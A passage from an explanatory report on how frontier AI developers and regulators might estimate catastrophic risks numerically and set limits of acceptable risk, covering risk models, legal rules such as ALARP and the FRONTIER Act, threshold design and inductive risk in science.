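(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 66%

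The chance of locking the files rises to about 0.35, and every other estimate that depends on malicious software changes as well.

Murray and colleagues' nine risk models are also Bayesian networks, but simple ones that each calculate the damage from one type of attack. They aren't designed to work out what success at one stage implies about another. Jackson and colleagues propose a network that covers more of the surrounding system, including what defenders do, and helps assessors monitor how close a risk is to a limit. Using phishing as an example, they consider how AI makes messages more convincing, improves targeting and increases the number of attacks, and how it helps stop those attacks. Their paper is more a plan for building such a network than a finished estimate.

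A larger network is also harder to fill in. A node with five yes-or-no causes needs probabilities for 32 combinations, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. Ordinary Bayesian networks can't contain loops, so they must be extended to represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other.

### Problems that neither method has solved

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) compares the two approaches and draws on a workshop with 22 experts. Malcolm Murray is one of its authors, so the paper is partly self-criticism.

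Most current risk models treat their quantities as independent, which the paper says is rarely justified. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably good at hiding it too. Suppose an AI model has to complete three stages and is equally likely to be strong, succeeding at each stage 80% of the time, or weak, succeeding at each 20% of the time. On average, each stage succeeds half the time, so an assessor who assumed independence would calculate the chance of all three succeeding as 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. The correct answer is the average of 51.2% (0.8³) and 0.8% (0.2³), which is 26%.

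Murray and colleagues reduce this error by asking about one level of AI ability at a time and by keeping each expert's answers together in the simulation. But they don't link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although they accept that easier attacks could attract more people. Adding such links takes more estimates, since five quantities have ten possible pairs and ten quantities have 45. A badly estimated link could also do more harm than good.

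The baseline is also becoming less reliable. Most of the data behind the nine baselines came from the years before attackers widely used AI. As AI becomes part of ordinary work, it will get harder to find out what attackers could do without it. The workshop paper suggests that assessors may eventually have to measure the difference AI makes in trials with recruited participants.

Data on real attacks are also limited. Incident records often don't show whether AI helped, and different sources can give very different figures for the damage. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) begins to fill this gap by matching a year of AI-aided attacks to the MITRE catalogue. Its results challenge the assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication, or range of techniques, shows how much risk the attacker poses. This raises doubts about the nine risk models, which classify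 attackers by the sophistication of the operations they can carry out.

There is no agreed way to check whether a risk model is right, because there are no past AI catastrophes to compare it with. Assessors can still check parts of a model, for example by predicting the result of a trial before it starts. This is worth doing because results can differ from expectations. In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, far fewer people finished the core tasks than the researchers had planned for.

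A risk model covers only the scenarios that somebody chose to include, so its total may be a lower bound on the real risk. A lower bound can help a company decide which defence to pay for first, but it can't show that a system is safe enough to release. Jackson and colleagues recommend building several risk models with different assumptions. Two models might give different estimates of the damage in dollars but the same answer about which safeguard would prevent the most damage, and that answer is enough for many decisions.

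### Is a number better than a word?

A figure like $144 million is the product of six guesses, so their errors multiply. If each guess were 50% too high, the result would be more than 11 times the true value. Errors in random directions would partly cancel, typically leaving the result wrong by a factor of two or three. But experts who read the same reports may well make the same mistakes. Some workshop participants doubted that more complex risk models were worthwhile with such poor data, because the extra detail could create a false sense of accuracy.

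The usual reply is that verbal ratings depend on the same guesses. A company that calls its risk "moderate" has also made assumptions about how many criminals will try and how often they will succeed, but nobody else can see them. Murray and colleagues add that a prediction of a "significant" increase is very hard to prove wrong. But if a risk model predicts ten times as much damage and the yearly figures hardly change, the assessors know to look for a mistake.

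Some companies have put numbers in their frameworks. Jackson and colleagues cite Magic, an AI developer whose critical threshold for cyberattacks includes a tenfold fall in the cost of finding new software flaws. OpenAI's 2023 framework suggested that a model could be high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people carrying out key cyber tasks. OpenAI later removed that figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why.

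The reply is a good reason to write the guesses down, but it doesn't make them more accurate. In the worked example, the company could say the damage would probably be between $50 million and $400 million a year, and that the main uncertainty is how many groups will try. This is more honest than "$144 million" and more useful than "moderate", because a reader who knows about criminal groups can see which assumption to challenge. The company could also ask its experts to estimate the total directly, before showing them the calculation. If they said $1 billion, the risk model would probably be missing something.

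Nuclear engineers had a similar dispute. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which Jackson and colleagues describe as the first large-scale attempt to estimate the chance of a catastrophe in this way. Critics attacked its numbers, and in 1979 the commission withdrew part of its support. But the study had also found that small failures contributed more to the risk than the huge ones regulators had focused on. Two months after the commission's decision, small failures started the accident at Three Mile Island.

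### Pricing a disaster that hasn't happened

In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) argues that the US government already has a suitable procedure. For years, the Treasury's terrorism insurance programme has required insurers to price hypothetical attacks. Carpenter proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

This would help most with severity. An insurer could estimate what it would pay if an attack shut down a group of hospitals for a week, without estimating how likely the attack was. If the government gave every insurer the same scenario, it could also see how much their estimates differed, which is difficult when each AI company invents its own scenario. Insurers would be less help with harms that their policies don't cover, and somebody would still have to estimate how many attackers would try and how many would succeed.

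## Setting the limit of acceptable risk

After adding a filter, the company with the virus test estimates a 1 in 20,000 chance each year that someone will use its model in an attack that kills at least 100 people. Its experts think the true figure could be between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. Whether the company can release the model depends on its rule for accepting risk, and the common rules can lead to different decisions for the same estimate.

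| Rule | The company may accept the risk if | What it has to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | The risk is below a number | The risk |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Reducing the risk further would cost far more than it is worth | The risk, and the cost and effect of each extra safeguard |
| Benefits outweigh risks | The model does more good than harm on average | The risk and the benefits |
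| No worse than a baseline | The model adds little to the risk that already exists | The risk with and without the model |
| Prohibition | Never | Whether the ban covers the model |

### Fixed limits

US aviation regulators set a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) converts this to one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. But if 10,000 airliners were in the air at every moment, that rate would mean a failure about every 11 years. A limit per hour or per use allows more accidents as use grows, so a yearly limit for the whole system makes more sense for catastrophes.

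The two British nuclear limits, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, are yearly, but they apply to the risk of death for one member of the public, which regulators call *individual risk*. The company can't use them for its virus estimate. A 1 in 20,000 chance of an attack that kills 100 people chosen at random from the world's population would give each person less than a 1 in a trillion chance of dying in it. Almost any AI disaster short of a global one would pass a test of individual risk, because the victims could be anywhere.

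The company needs a limit on *societal risk*, the chance that one event kills many people. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) found that regulators often use the same limit for individual risk, 1 in a million a year, but differ widely on societal risk. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, a British limit for transporting dangerous substances accepts a probability of 1 in a million a year, while a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels accepts only 1 in 100 billion. A company could therefore find precedents for a very wide range of limits.

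Dutch nuclear regulators use a formula that becomes stricter as accidents get larger. For an accident that kills 10 × N people, the highest acceptable yearly chance is:

0.00001 / N²

That gives limits of 1 in 100,000 for 10 deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths and 1 in a billion for 1,000 deaths. This is the steeper version of Farmer's line, with a = 2. The company's estimate of the virus risk is 500 times the limit.

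Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. Some looked at the risks people already take, such as driving. A few compared costs and benefits. Notably, shipping regulators calculated how much benefit aviation produces for each death and applied the same ratio to ships. They measured benefit by company revenue, which Koessler and colleagues think would work badly for AI because a developer's revenue may not reflect scientific advances.

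A limit also has to specify where and when the harm must happen to count. US nuclear regulators consider people within one mile of a plant for individual risk and the population within 50 miles for societal risk. An AI company would probably have to count the whole world. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period would fit the business cycle, but point out that it would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

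### As low as reasonably practicable

A single fixed limit gives a company no reason to reduce a risk that is already below it, even if another safeguard would cost almost nothing. Many industries therefore use two limits. Nobody may accept a risk above the upper limit, whatever it would cost to reduce. If the risk is between the two limits, the operator must keep it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This rule comes from Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, and operators usually meet it by adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit.

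If an attack that would kill 100,000 people has a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening each year, a better filter that halves that chance would save an average of 100,000 × 1/40,000, or 2.5 lives a year. If the company values a life at $10 million, that benefit is worth $25 million a year. The filter would clearly be worth buying for $5 million a year. The company should probably also buy it for $30 million a year, because a cost slightly above the benefit isn't grossly disproportionate. It could refuse to pay $2 billion a year. If the attack would kill only 100 people, the same reduction in its probability would be worth $25,000 a year.

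Critics say the rule is vague and can make companies too cautious and discourage innovation. It is easier to apply to a steel valve with a price and a known failure rate than to an AI filter whose effect has to be guessed. But to do the calculation, a company must at least list the safeguards it decided not to buy.

### Benefits that outweigh the risk

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft that would put a different rule into American law. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

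The best argument for this rule is that it treats useful and useless models differently. Under a fixed limit, a model that helps to cure cancer is allowed to pose no more risk than one that writes limericks. Most people would probably accept a little more risk for a cancer cure.

But the definition would also allow some very large risks. If a model's expected benefits were $60 billion a year and the disaster would cost $1 trillion, the benefits would exceed the expected harm at any yearly chance of disaster below 6%. That 6% is 600 times the 1 in 10,000 that British nuclear regulators call unacceptable for an individual. Suppose the chance was 5%, and a filter costing $1 million would cut it to 1%. On a plain reading of the definition, the company wouldn't need the filter, because the benefits already exceed the expected harm of $50 billion, but under ALARP it would have to buy it.

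A law could avoid both problems by combining the rules. It would set a fixed upper limit on risk, require worthwhile safeguards, and weigh any remaining risk against the benefits. Koessler and colleagues describe guidance under which benefits can't justify a risk above the limit, but they add that regulators should consider benefits when setting it.

In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a stand-alone bill that *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes as drawn from the broader draft. The version introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives kept the definition almost unchanged, including its comparison of benefits and risks, and added only that the model must be available or in use in interstate or foreign commerce. The Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), in its summary, calls the definition the benchmark for independent assessments.

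The definition would matter to the auditors because the government would license them only if their methods were adequate to ensure that models met the standard. An auditor could lose its licence if a model it had verified fell short, unless the auditor had identified the problem and the developer had not made the recommended fixes. Auditors would therefore have to judge a model's benefits as well as its dangers, but specialists in computer security or virology have no special skill at predicting benefits.

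In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a September committee session to amend the bill, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor.

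### Baselines and bans

A company can also accept a risk because its model adds little to the risk that already exists. Koessler and colleagues think a limit on added risk is usually right when AI worsens an old danger, such as cyberattacks, but they want it set in absolute numbers. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would mean far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

They also warn against counting AI systems that competitors have not yet released. If every company assumes its rivals will soon release something dangerous, each can use that assumption to excuse doing the same.

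Some developers have written this kind of exception into their frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a clause from Anthropic's May 2025 policy, in which Anthropic said it might lower its own requirements if another developer released a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small." OpenAI's framework had a similar provision. This reasoning holds for a single release, but it lets the least careful developer loosen the limit for everyone else.

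A ban avoids the need to estimate how large a risk is. Under the Delaney Clause, a 1958 US law, regulators could not approve a food additive that caused cancer in people or animals, however small the dose. In 1977, after saccharin caused tumours in rats, officials proposed banning it. But many people wanted the sweetener and thought the risk was tiny, and Congress kept it on the market.

For AI, a ban is most useful where a mistake would be irreversible and nobody trusts the risk estimates. A company might promise never to publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of a model that can design new pathogens, since anyone who has the weights can run the model and the company couldn't take them back. The ban would avoid arguments about how likely harm is, but the company would still have to test whether its model could design new pathogens.

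### From computing power to risk

A risk estimate takes a long time to produce and may be wrong by a factor of ten or more, so regulators and developers also set limits on things they can measure more easily. Koessler and colleagues describe a chain of three kinds of limit.

A *compute threshold* is a limit on the amount of calculation used to train a model. Developers know that amount early, and it is hard to dispute. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations to identify models that may pose systemic risk, while the FRONTIER Act would use 10²⁶. But compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and an even rougher guide to how much harm it might cause. Koessler and colleagues would use compute thresholds only to pick out the models that need closer examination.

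Capability thresholds are more informative, and Koessler and colleagues would make them the main trigger for extra safeguards. A risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm, would be the ideal basis for a decision if the estimates were good enough. (The names can confuse. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to state "risk thresholds" for judging whether a model has a dangerous capability, which makes them capability thresholds in this scheme.)

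A company can work backward along the chain, using a risk model to turn a risk threshold into a capability threshold. Suppose ten groups a year would try to make a virus with the model's help. A group that finished the laboratory work would still have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 100 people, because it would also have to avoid the police and spread the virus. If q is the chance that a group finishes the laboratory work, the yearly risk is about:

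10 × q × 0.001 = 0.01q

For the risk to stay below a limit of 1 in 10,000, q must be below 1%. The company then asks experts what test result would correspond to a 1% chance. If they say that volunteers would average seven steps out of ten, the company has a reason for the rule "no release above seven steps", which could otherwise have been arbitrary.

Koessler and colleagues found that companies setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether a capability could cause great harm, and paid little attention to how likely that harm was. This can make a threshold too strict, because attackers may not exist or may fail for other reasons. It can also leave two thresholds at very different levels of risk, so a company spends heavily on reducing the smaller one.

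### Why the limit should inform the decision

Koessler and colleagues prefer risk thresholds in principle, but recommend that for now these thresholds inform decisions without determining them, mainly because risk estimates are too unreliable. Developers have few past incidents to learn from, experts don't understand well why AI systems fail, and the relevant facts are split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know more about terrorists. A company that followed its estimate mechanically might release a dangerous model or withhold a safe one because it guessed wrong about how many groups would attack.

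Crossing a risk threshold could require the company to tell its board or a regulator, who might have the power to veto the release. It could also trigger another round of tests by outsiders. The company might use its risk estimate to check its capability thresholds, but keep a threshold unchanged if it had good reason to distrust the estimate.

This is sensible advice about bad estimates, but it weakens one of the main benefits of a limit. Koessler and colleagues themselves argue that a limit set in advance stops companies from deciding afterwards that whatever risk they found is acceptable. If the limit is only one consideration among many, a company can still do that by giving more weight to the others.

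One way to reduce the problem is to treat estimates above and below the limit differently. An estimate above the limit would stop the release unless the board explained in writing why the estimate was wrong. An estimate below the limit would not be enough for a release if the model had crossed a capability threshold without the required safeguards. An unreliable estimate could then delay a release but not justify one by itself.

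### Pairing capabilities with safeguards

The seven-step rule assumes that the model has no safeguards. Campos and colleagues account for them by turning a company's *risk tolerance*, the level of risk it commits not to exceed, into pairs of measurable limits. A *key risk indicator* is a sign of how dangerous the model is, such as its score on a test. A *key control indicator* is a sign of how well the safeguards work, such as the share of attacks they stop. When the risk indicator reaches a set value, the control indicator has to reach a matching one.

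In the virus example, let s be the share of groups that get past the filter, and assume that the others have no chance of success. The yearly risk becomes 0.01 × q × s, so the limit of 1 in 10,000 requires q × s to be at most 1%.

| Chance that a group with full access finishes the laboratory work | Largest share of groups that may get past the filter |
|---|---|
| 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% |
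| 50% | 2% |

Any two of the company's risk tolerance, the model's capabilities and the strength of the safeguards determine the third. Campos and colleagues note that developers have few safeguards against the most serious AI risks, so in practice they may have to limit the model's capabilities. If the required safeguards aren't achievable, the company has to stop development until they are.

The pairs show outsiders what a company has promised. An auditor could try to check whether more than 10% of groups get past the filter, whereas "We will apply strong safeguards to dangerous models" could mean almost anything. The weak point is the risk model that connects the columns. If 100 groups tried instead of ten, every figure in the second column would have to be a tenth as large.

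Campos and colleagues would eventually like to state the tolerance as probability multiplied by severity, but for now they would accept a numerical probability for a described scenario. Their example is a limit of 10% on the yearly chance that a language model helps somebody damage critical infrastructure. The format is clear, but 10% a year is very high if the damage includes a long national blackout. The limit would be easier to judge if the scenario specified how much damage counted.

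### Which figure to compare with the limit

Suppose the company has set its limit for the virus attack at 1 in 10,000 a year. Its experts think the most likely figure is 1 in 20,000, but their range runs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. The company still can't tell whether it has met the limit, because the answer depends on which figure it uses.

| Figure | Yearly chance | Compared with the limit | Result |
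|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the range | 1 in 100,000 | One tenth | Accept |
| Best estimate | 1 in 20,000 | Half | Accept |
| Average | About 1 in 5,000 | Twice | Reject |
| Top of the range | 1 in 1,000 | Ten times | Reject |

The average comes from the PERT formula, and it is higher than the best estimate because the top of the range is so far above the rest.

For a single year, the average is the right estimate of how likely this attack is. Someone who thinks a coin's chance of landing heads is equally likely to be 10% or 90% should put the probability of heads on the next toss at 50%.

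Using the top of the range is more cautious, which may be justified when the harm is irreversible. But a model is then more likely to fail the test if the experts assessing it admit that they know little, because they will give a wider range. A company that wanted to release its model would therefore have a reason to hire overconfident experts, who give narrower ranges.

A safety margin is another way to be cautious, and the European code requires one when a company judges whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for possible changes in the danger itself, such as a model becoming more capable after the assessment. It must also cover weaknesses in the assessment and safeguards that fail or that attackers get around. The code requires the margin to be appropriate but doesn't specify its size.

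The company might allow a factor of 2 for later gains in capability, 2 for abilities that its tests missed and 2.5 for safeguards that work less well than expected. Multiplied together, these give a margin of 10, so the best estimate would have to be below 1 in 100,000 to meet a limit of 1 in 10,000. The company's estimate of 1 in 20,000 is five times too high. Koessler and colleagues would use larger margins for more serious and less reversible harms.

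The company should avoid counting the same doubt twice, so any margin it adds should cover only what its experts left out. If the experts widened their range because the tests might have missed something, the average already reflects that, and adding a factor of 2 for missed abilities would make the rule stricter than the company intended.

### Writing the rule first

Before seeing the estimate, managers need to fix the limit and write down which figure they will use and how large the margin will be. If they fix only the limit, they could still look at the table above and decide that they had meant to use the best estimate all along.

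With a complete rule, the people at Friday's meeting would not have to argue about what the limit meant. For example, the rule might be to release the model only if the company's average estimate of the residual risk, doubled to allow for later gains in capability, is below 1 in 10,000 a year. The doubled average is about 1 in 2,500, so the company would have to cut the risk to below about a quarter of its present level before release.

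Campos and colleagues recommend doing most of this work before the final training run. A company can set its tolerance, build its risk models and choose its paired limits before the model is finished, leaving mainly the measurements and the search for unexpected risks for later. A company can also agree to a strict limit more easily before it has spent heavily on a model that might fail it.

Setting a limit in advance may put pressure on scientists to produce estimates just below it, such as 1 in 11,000 when the limit is 1 in 10,000. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors. They also suggest dividing the work, so that one assessor estimates how much a model helps with planning a biological weapon, another how much it helps with obtaining the materials, and others how much it helps with the later stages. An assessor who sees only one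 stage can't easily adjust their estimate to bring the total under the limit.

### What developers have committed to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from the research organisation SaferAI, scored the published frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria. The criteria were in four equally weighted groups, covering how companies identify risks, analyse and evaluate them, reduce them, and organise their decisions. Each criterion got a score from 0%, if the framework didn't mention it, to 100%. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks and two others reviewed the scores.

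Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

Every developer scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Meta did best with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Several companies described the harms they wanted to prevent, sometimes with figures. For example, xAI referred to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. But no company specified both a severity of harm and the probability of that harm it would accept. OpenAI defined severe harm in deaths and dollars but did not say whether a 1% yearly chance of it would be too high.

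The companies also did badly on the other half of Campos and colleagues' pairs. None scored above 10% for numerical requirements for safeguards against misuse, such as a rule that fewer than 1% of attempts to jailbreak the model may succeed. They did somewhat better on commitments to stop, where Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI each scored 50%. But xAI wrote only that it "may" temporarily shut down a system whose risks were "material and unjustifiable".

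SaferAI's scores are based on what companies published, so a developer could score badly despite a careful private process, or score well while ignoring its own promises. The criteria came from the framework by Campos and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the scoring, so the percentages partly measure how closely companies follow SaferAI's own proposal. AI Lab Watch, which also considers evidence beyond the frameworks, scored Meta well below Google DeepMind (5% and 20%), while SaferAI scored them almost equally (21% and 20%). SaferAI's assessment also predates Anthropic's revised policy of February 2026.

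The finding on risk tolerance depends less on these choices than the overall scores do, because anyone can check whether a framework states an acceptable probability, however the researchers weighted the 65 criteria. A company accepts some probability of disaster whenever it releases a model, even if it objects that its estimates are too poor for a stated limit to be useful. Without that limit, nobody outside the company can tell whether the probability it accepts has risen since the last release.

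### Adding several risks together

A model can pass every separate limit and still be too dangerous overall. Here are three risks from one model, with a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, or 100 in a million:

| Risk | Yearly chance | Below 100 in a million? |
|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | 50 in a million | Yes |
| Cyberattack | 40 in a million | Yes |
| Loss of control | 30 in a million | Yes |
| Total | 120 in a million | No |

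Adding the chances slightly overstates the probability that at least one disaster happens, because two could happen in the same year. The total never understates that probability, even if the risks are connected, so it is a safe figure to compare with the limit.

Koessler and colleagues point out that a limit should be stricter when it covers fewer kinds of accident. The company could divide its 100 in a million equally and allow each risk about 33, but it would then have to reduce both the biological risk and the cyber risk. With one combined limit, it could cut the cyber risk from 40 to 15 and leave the others unchanged, which would bring the total to 95. For rocket launches, American regulators replaced separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast with a single combined limit of 100 in a million.

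A combined limit lets a company reduce whichever risk is cheapest to reduce. The disadvantage is that one very uncertain estimate can use up the whole allowance, or make more of it seem available than really is. If the company has badly underestimated the risk of loss of control, it may accept too much risk of a cyberattack. Setting a maximum for each risk as well as for the total gives some protection. Similarly, the EU's AI Act requires that for what it calls high-risk systems, both the remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk be acceptable.

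Risks can be totalled by adding their averages, but not by adding their best estimates or the tops of their ranges. If three risks each had the same range as the virus attack, their averages would add up to about 1 in 1,700. Their best estimates would add up to about 1 in 6,700, which is too low because it assumes that the experts haven't underestimated any of the three. The tops of their ranges would add up to 3 in 1,000, which is too high unless the experts have underestimated all three by as much as the ranges allow.

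Benefits should also be counted only once. Suppose a model's benefits are worth $100 million a year, and each of three risks has an expected annual cost of $40 million. The benefits exceed the cost of each risk but not their combined cost of $120 million, so a company that approved the risks one at a time would be counting the same benefits three times.

None of this arithmetic works when risks are rated by capability level or described in words. A company that rates a model by its worst risk gives it the same rating whether it has one risk that bad or ten. The company can still refuse to release a model that exceeds any single limit, but it can't tell whether several acceptable risks add up to an unacceptable total unless somebody estimates them in the same units, such as deaths or dollars.

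Risks also add up across companies. Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems. Like Koessler and colleagues, they would prefer regulators to set it. If a regulator allowed the whole industry a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year and there were ten developers, an equal share would be 1 in 100,000 each. The company with the virus test, at 1 in 20,000, would be using five times its share.

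## Judgements that measurement cannot supply

Suppose a company's directors all accept that its model adds a 1 in 20,000 chance each year of an attack that kills at least 100 people. One director wants to release the model because it helps hospitals find new antibiotics. Another wants to wait because the people who might die never agreed to the risk. More tests wouldn't settle this argument, because the directors already agree about the facts.

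### What the estimate leaves open

Koessler and colleagues describe three trade-offs behind any limit on risk: how to weigh harm against benefit, how much the cost of safeguards should matter, and how cautious to be when all of these are uncertain. Whoever sets the limit also has to consider who bears the risk, whether those people agreed to it, and whether an irreversible disaster should count for more than its expected loss.

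Harms and benefits are easier to compare in a common unit, usually money. But it is hard to put a dollar value on the harm from disinformation, the benefit of a scientific discovery, or a human life. An economist can find out how much extra people pay for safer cars, but that doesn't establish whether a company may use the figure to make decisions about other people's lives.

Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions with high stakes, great uncertainty and unquantifiable harms. One alternative is *robust decision making*, used by climate planners, who test each option against many plausible futures on several measures of success and look for one that does tolerably well in most futures. This avoids relying on a single probability, but somebody still has to choose the measures and decide what counts as "tolerably well". The method is also largely untested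 for frontier AI.

The downsides of a safeguard include more than what the company pays for it. A filter that blocks questions about viruses will also turn away some vaccine researchers. The company loses a few subscriptions as a result, but the public may also miss out on a vaccine. An analysis that counts only the company's losses would understate the filter's downsides.

The benefits and the risk may also go to different people, which an average over everyone doesn't show. The company's investors and customers gain from a release, but an outbreak could kill people in countries where the company doesn't offer the model. Koessler and colleagues note that limits on likelihood and severity mostly reflect a concern for total welfare, but regulators can include other principles. For example, US oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter limits for risks to schools, hospitals and prisons.

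Some rules make a risk acceptable if the people exposed to it have consented. This works for a patient who signs a form before an operation. But a pandemic could reach eight billion people, and if each of them had to agree, any one person could veto every AI model. The same requirement would let one person veto every power station. Elections and public consultations are weaker forms of consent, but they are better than letting a company assume that everyone has agreed.

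### When a disaster can't be undone

A 1 in a million yearly chance of killing a million people has the same expected loss as one death a year. An insurer with thousands of policies can treat such risks as equal because its profits in good years cover its losses in bad ones. That reasoning fails for a loss like human extinction, because no good years would follow to make up for it. A 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of extinction adds up to about 9.5% over a century.

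*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for frontier AI, points out that in a conventional risk assessment even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe would make the severity appear infinite. The calculation then can't be used to compare risks, because any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is infinity. A 1 in 10 chance of extinction would look no worse than a 1 in a trillion chance. Waiting to deploy a model might also carry a tiny chance of extinction, perhaps because the model would have helped to stop a natural pandemic. Deploying and waiting would then both have an infinite expected loss.

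A company can avoid this by comparing the chances of extinction directly, or by giving extinction an enormous but finite cost. At $10 million per life, the deaths of everyone now alive would cost about $80,000 trillion. Someone who also counts the people who would never be born could defend a figure thousands of times higher.

### How the cost of a mistake changes the evidence needed

Value judgements also affect how much evidence is enough. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists can't avoid making them. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses, and no hypothesis is completely certain. A scientist who accepts one has therefore decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.

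Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal amount of poison with a batch of belt buckles that might be faulty. People rightly demand much stronger evidence that the drug is safe, because a mistake could kill somebody. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had considered the question in that form.

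Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. Here is how it affects a release. Suppose a company can either release a model now or spend a year on safety work that would remove the risk of a global disaster. The delay would cost $1 billion and the disaster would cost $10 trillion. If p is the probability that releasing now causes the disaster, release is worth it only if:

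p × $10 trillion < $1 billion

p < 1 in 10,000

The line moves when the values change:

| Cost of delay | Cost of the disaster | Release is worth it only below |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 trillion | 1 in 10,000 |
| $1 billion | $20 trillion | 1 in 20,000 |
| $1 billion | $100 trillion | 1 in 100,000 |
| $5 billion | $10 trillion | 1 in 2,000 |

If the company's estimate is 1 in 15,000, the first row favours release. But $10 trillion is the cost of a million deaths at $10 million each. A director who values each life at $20 million would use the second row and choose to wait, given the same test results and the same estimate.

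The threshold for release also depends on facts that scientists can investigate, such as how much a year of safety work would reduce the risk. If the work would remove only half of the risk, release would be worth it when the risk is below 1 in 5,000.

The same problem arises with ordinary AI tests. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) considers a competition to predict how people's lives would turn out, in which even the best models scored poorly. Deciding how much to read into those scores means weighing two possible mistakes. If readers wrongly conclude that lives are hard to predict, governments may give up on tools that would have made their policies more effective, but if they wrongly conclude the opposite, governments may waste public money and harm the people they meant to help.

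### Can scientists just report a probability?

The obvious answer to Rudner is that scientists should report the probability and let somebody else decide whether it is low enough. Jeffrey (1956) made this case in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, using the example of a batch of polio vaccine. A doctor may want to give the vaccine to children, and a vet may want it for pet monkeys. The evidence that the batch is free of live virus might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so a scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe will be wrong for one of them. Always using the stricter standard would force the vet to throw away vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. If the scientist reports a probability instead, the doctor and the vet can each make their own decision.

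Stating a risk as a number suits AI well because many people use the same estimate. A hospital choosing an assistant, an insurer setting a price and a government considering a ban all have different things to lose, so "low risk" can't be the right answer for all of them. An estimate such as "1 in 20,000 a year" might be useful to each.

Rudner had already considered this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 1 in 20,000 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 1 in 20,000, which also requires deciding whether the evidence is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his own view, and conceded that these difficulties might be fatal to it.

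The philosopher Heather Douglas later raised a more practical problem in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), arguing that scientists take inductive risks long before they have a probability to report. Her examples come from research on dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants.

In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats that had received dioxin for two years. Regulators relied heavily on its count of liver tumours in the female rats. A pathologist working for the US Environmental Protection Agency re-examined the same liver slides in 1980, and seven pathologists did so in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The three counts differed. The seven pathologists disagreed about how to classify some slides, so they voted, and called agreement among any four of them a consensus. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the third count.

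A pathologist who calls every doubtful growth harmless will miss some cancers, and the rules may then be too weak to protect the public. Calling them all cancerous will produce false alarms, and industry may pay for rules it doesn't need. Hiding the dose from the pathologists would normally help, but here the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers, so the pathologists could tell which rats had received the most dioxin. Most of the doubtful cases were in those rats.

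The researchers then had to decide whether small doses cause any cancer. With only 50 female rats at each dose, the study couldn't detect an increase of one percentage point, so finding no effect at the lowest dose didn't show that this dose was safe. Countries that assumed a safe dose existed set their limits about 100 times higher than countries that didn't.

AI assessors make similar choices. If a volunteer in the company's virus test finishes a step but contaminates the sample, the assessors have to decide whether that counts as success. They also have to choose a statistical standard. The usual one allows a trial at most a 5% chance of reporting an effect that isn't there. But the laboratory trial with 153 novices had about a 64% chance of missing a doubling of the odds that they would finish the core tasks. A researcher who worried more about biological weapons than about delayed products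 could reasonably accept more false alarms to miss fewer real dangers.

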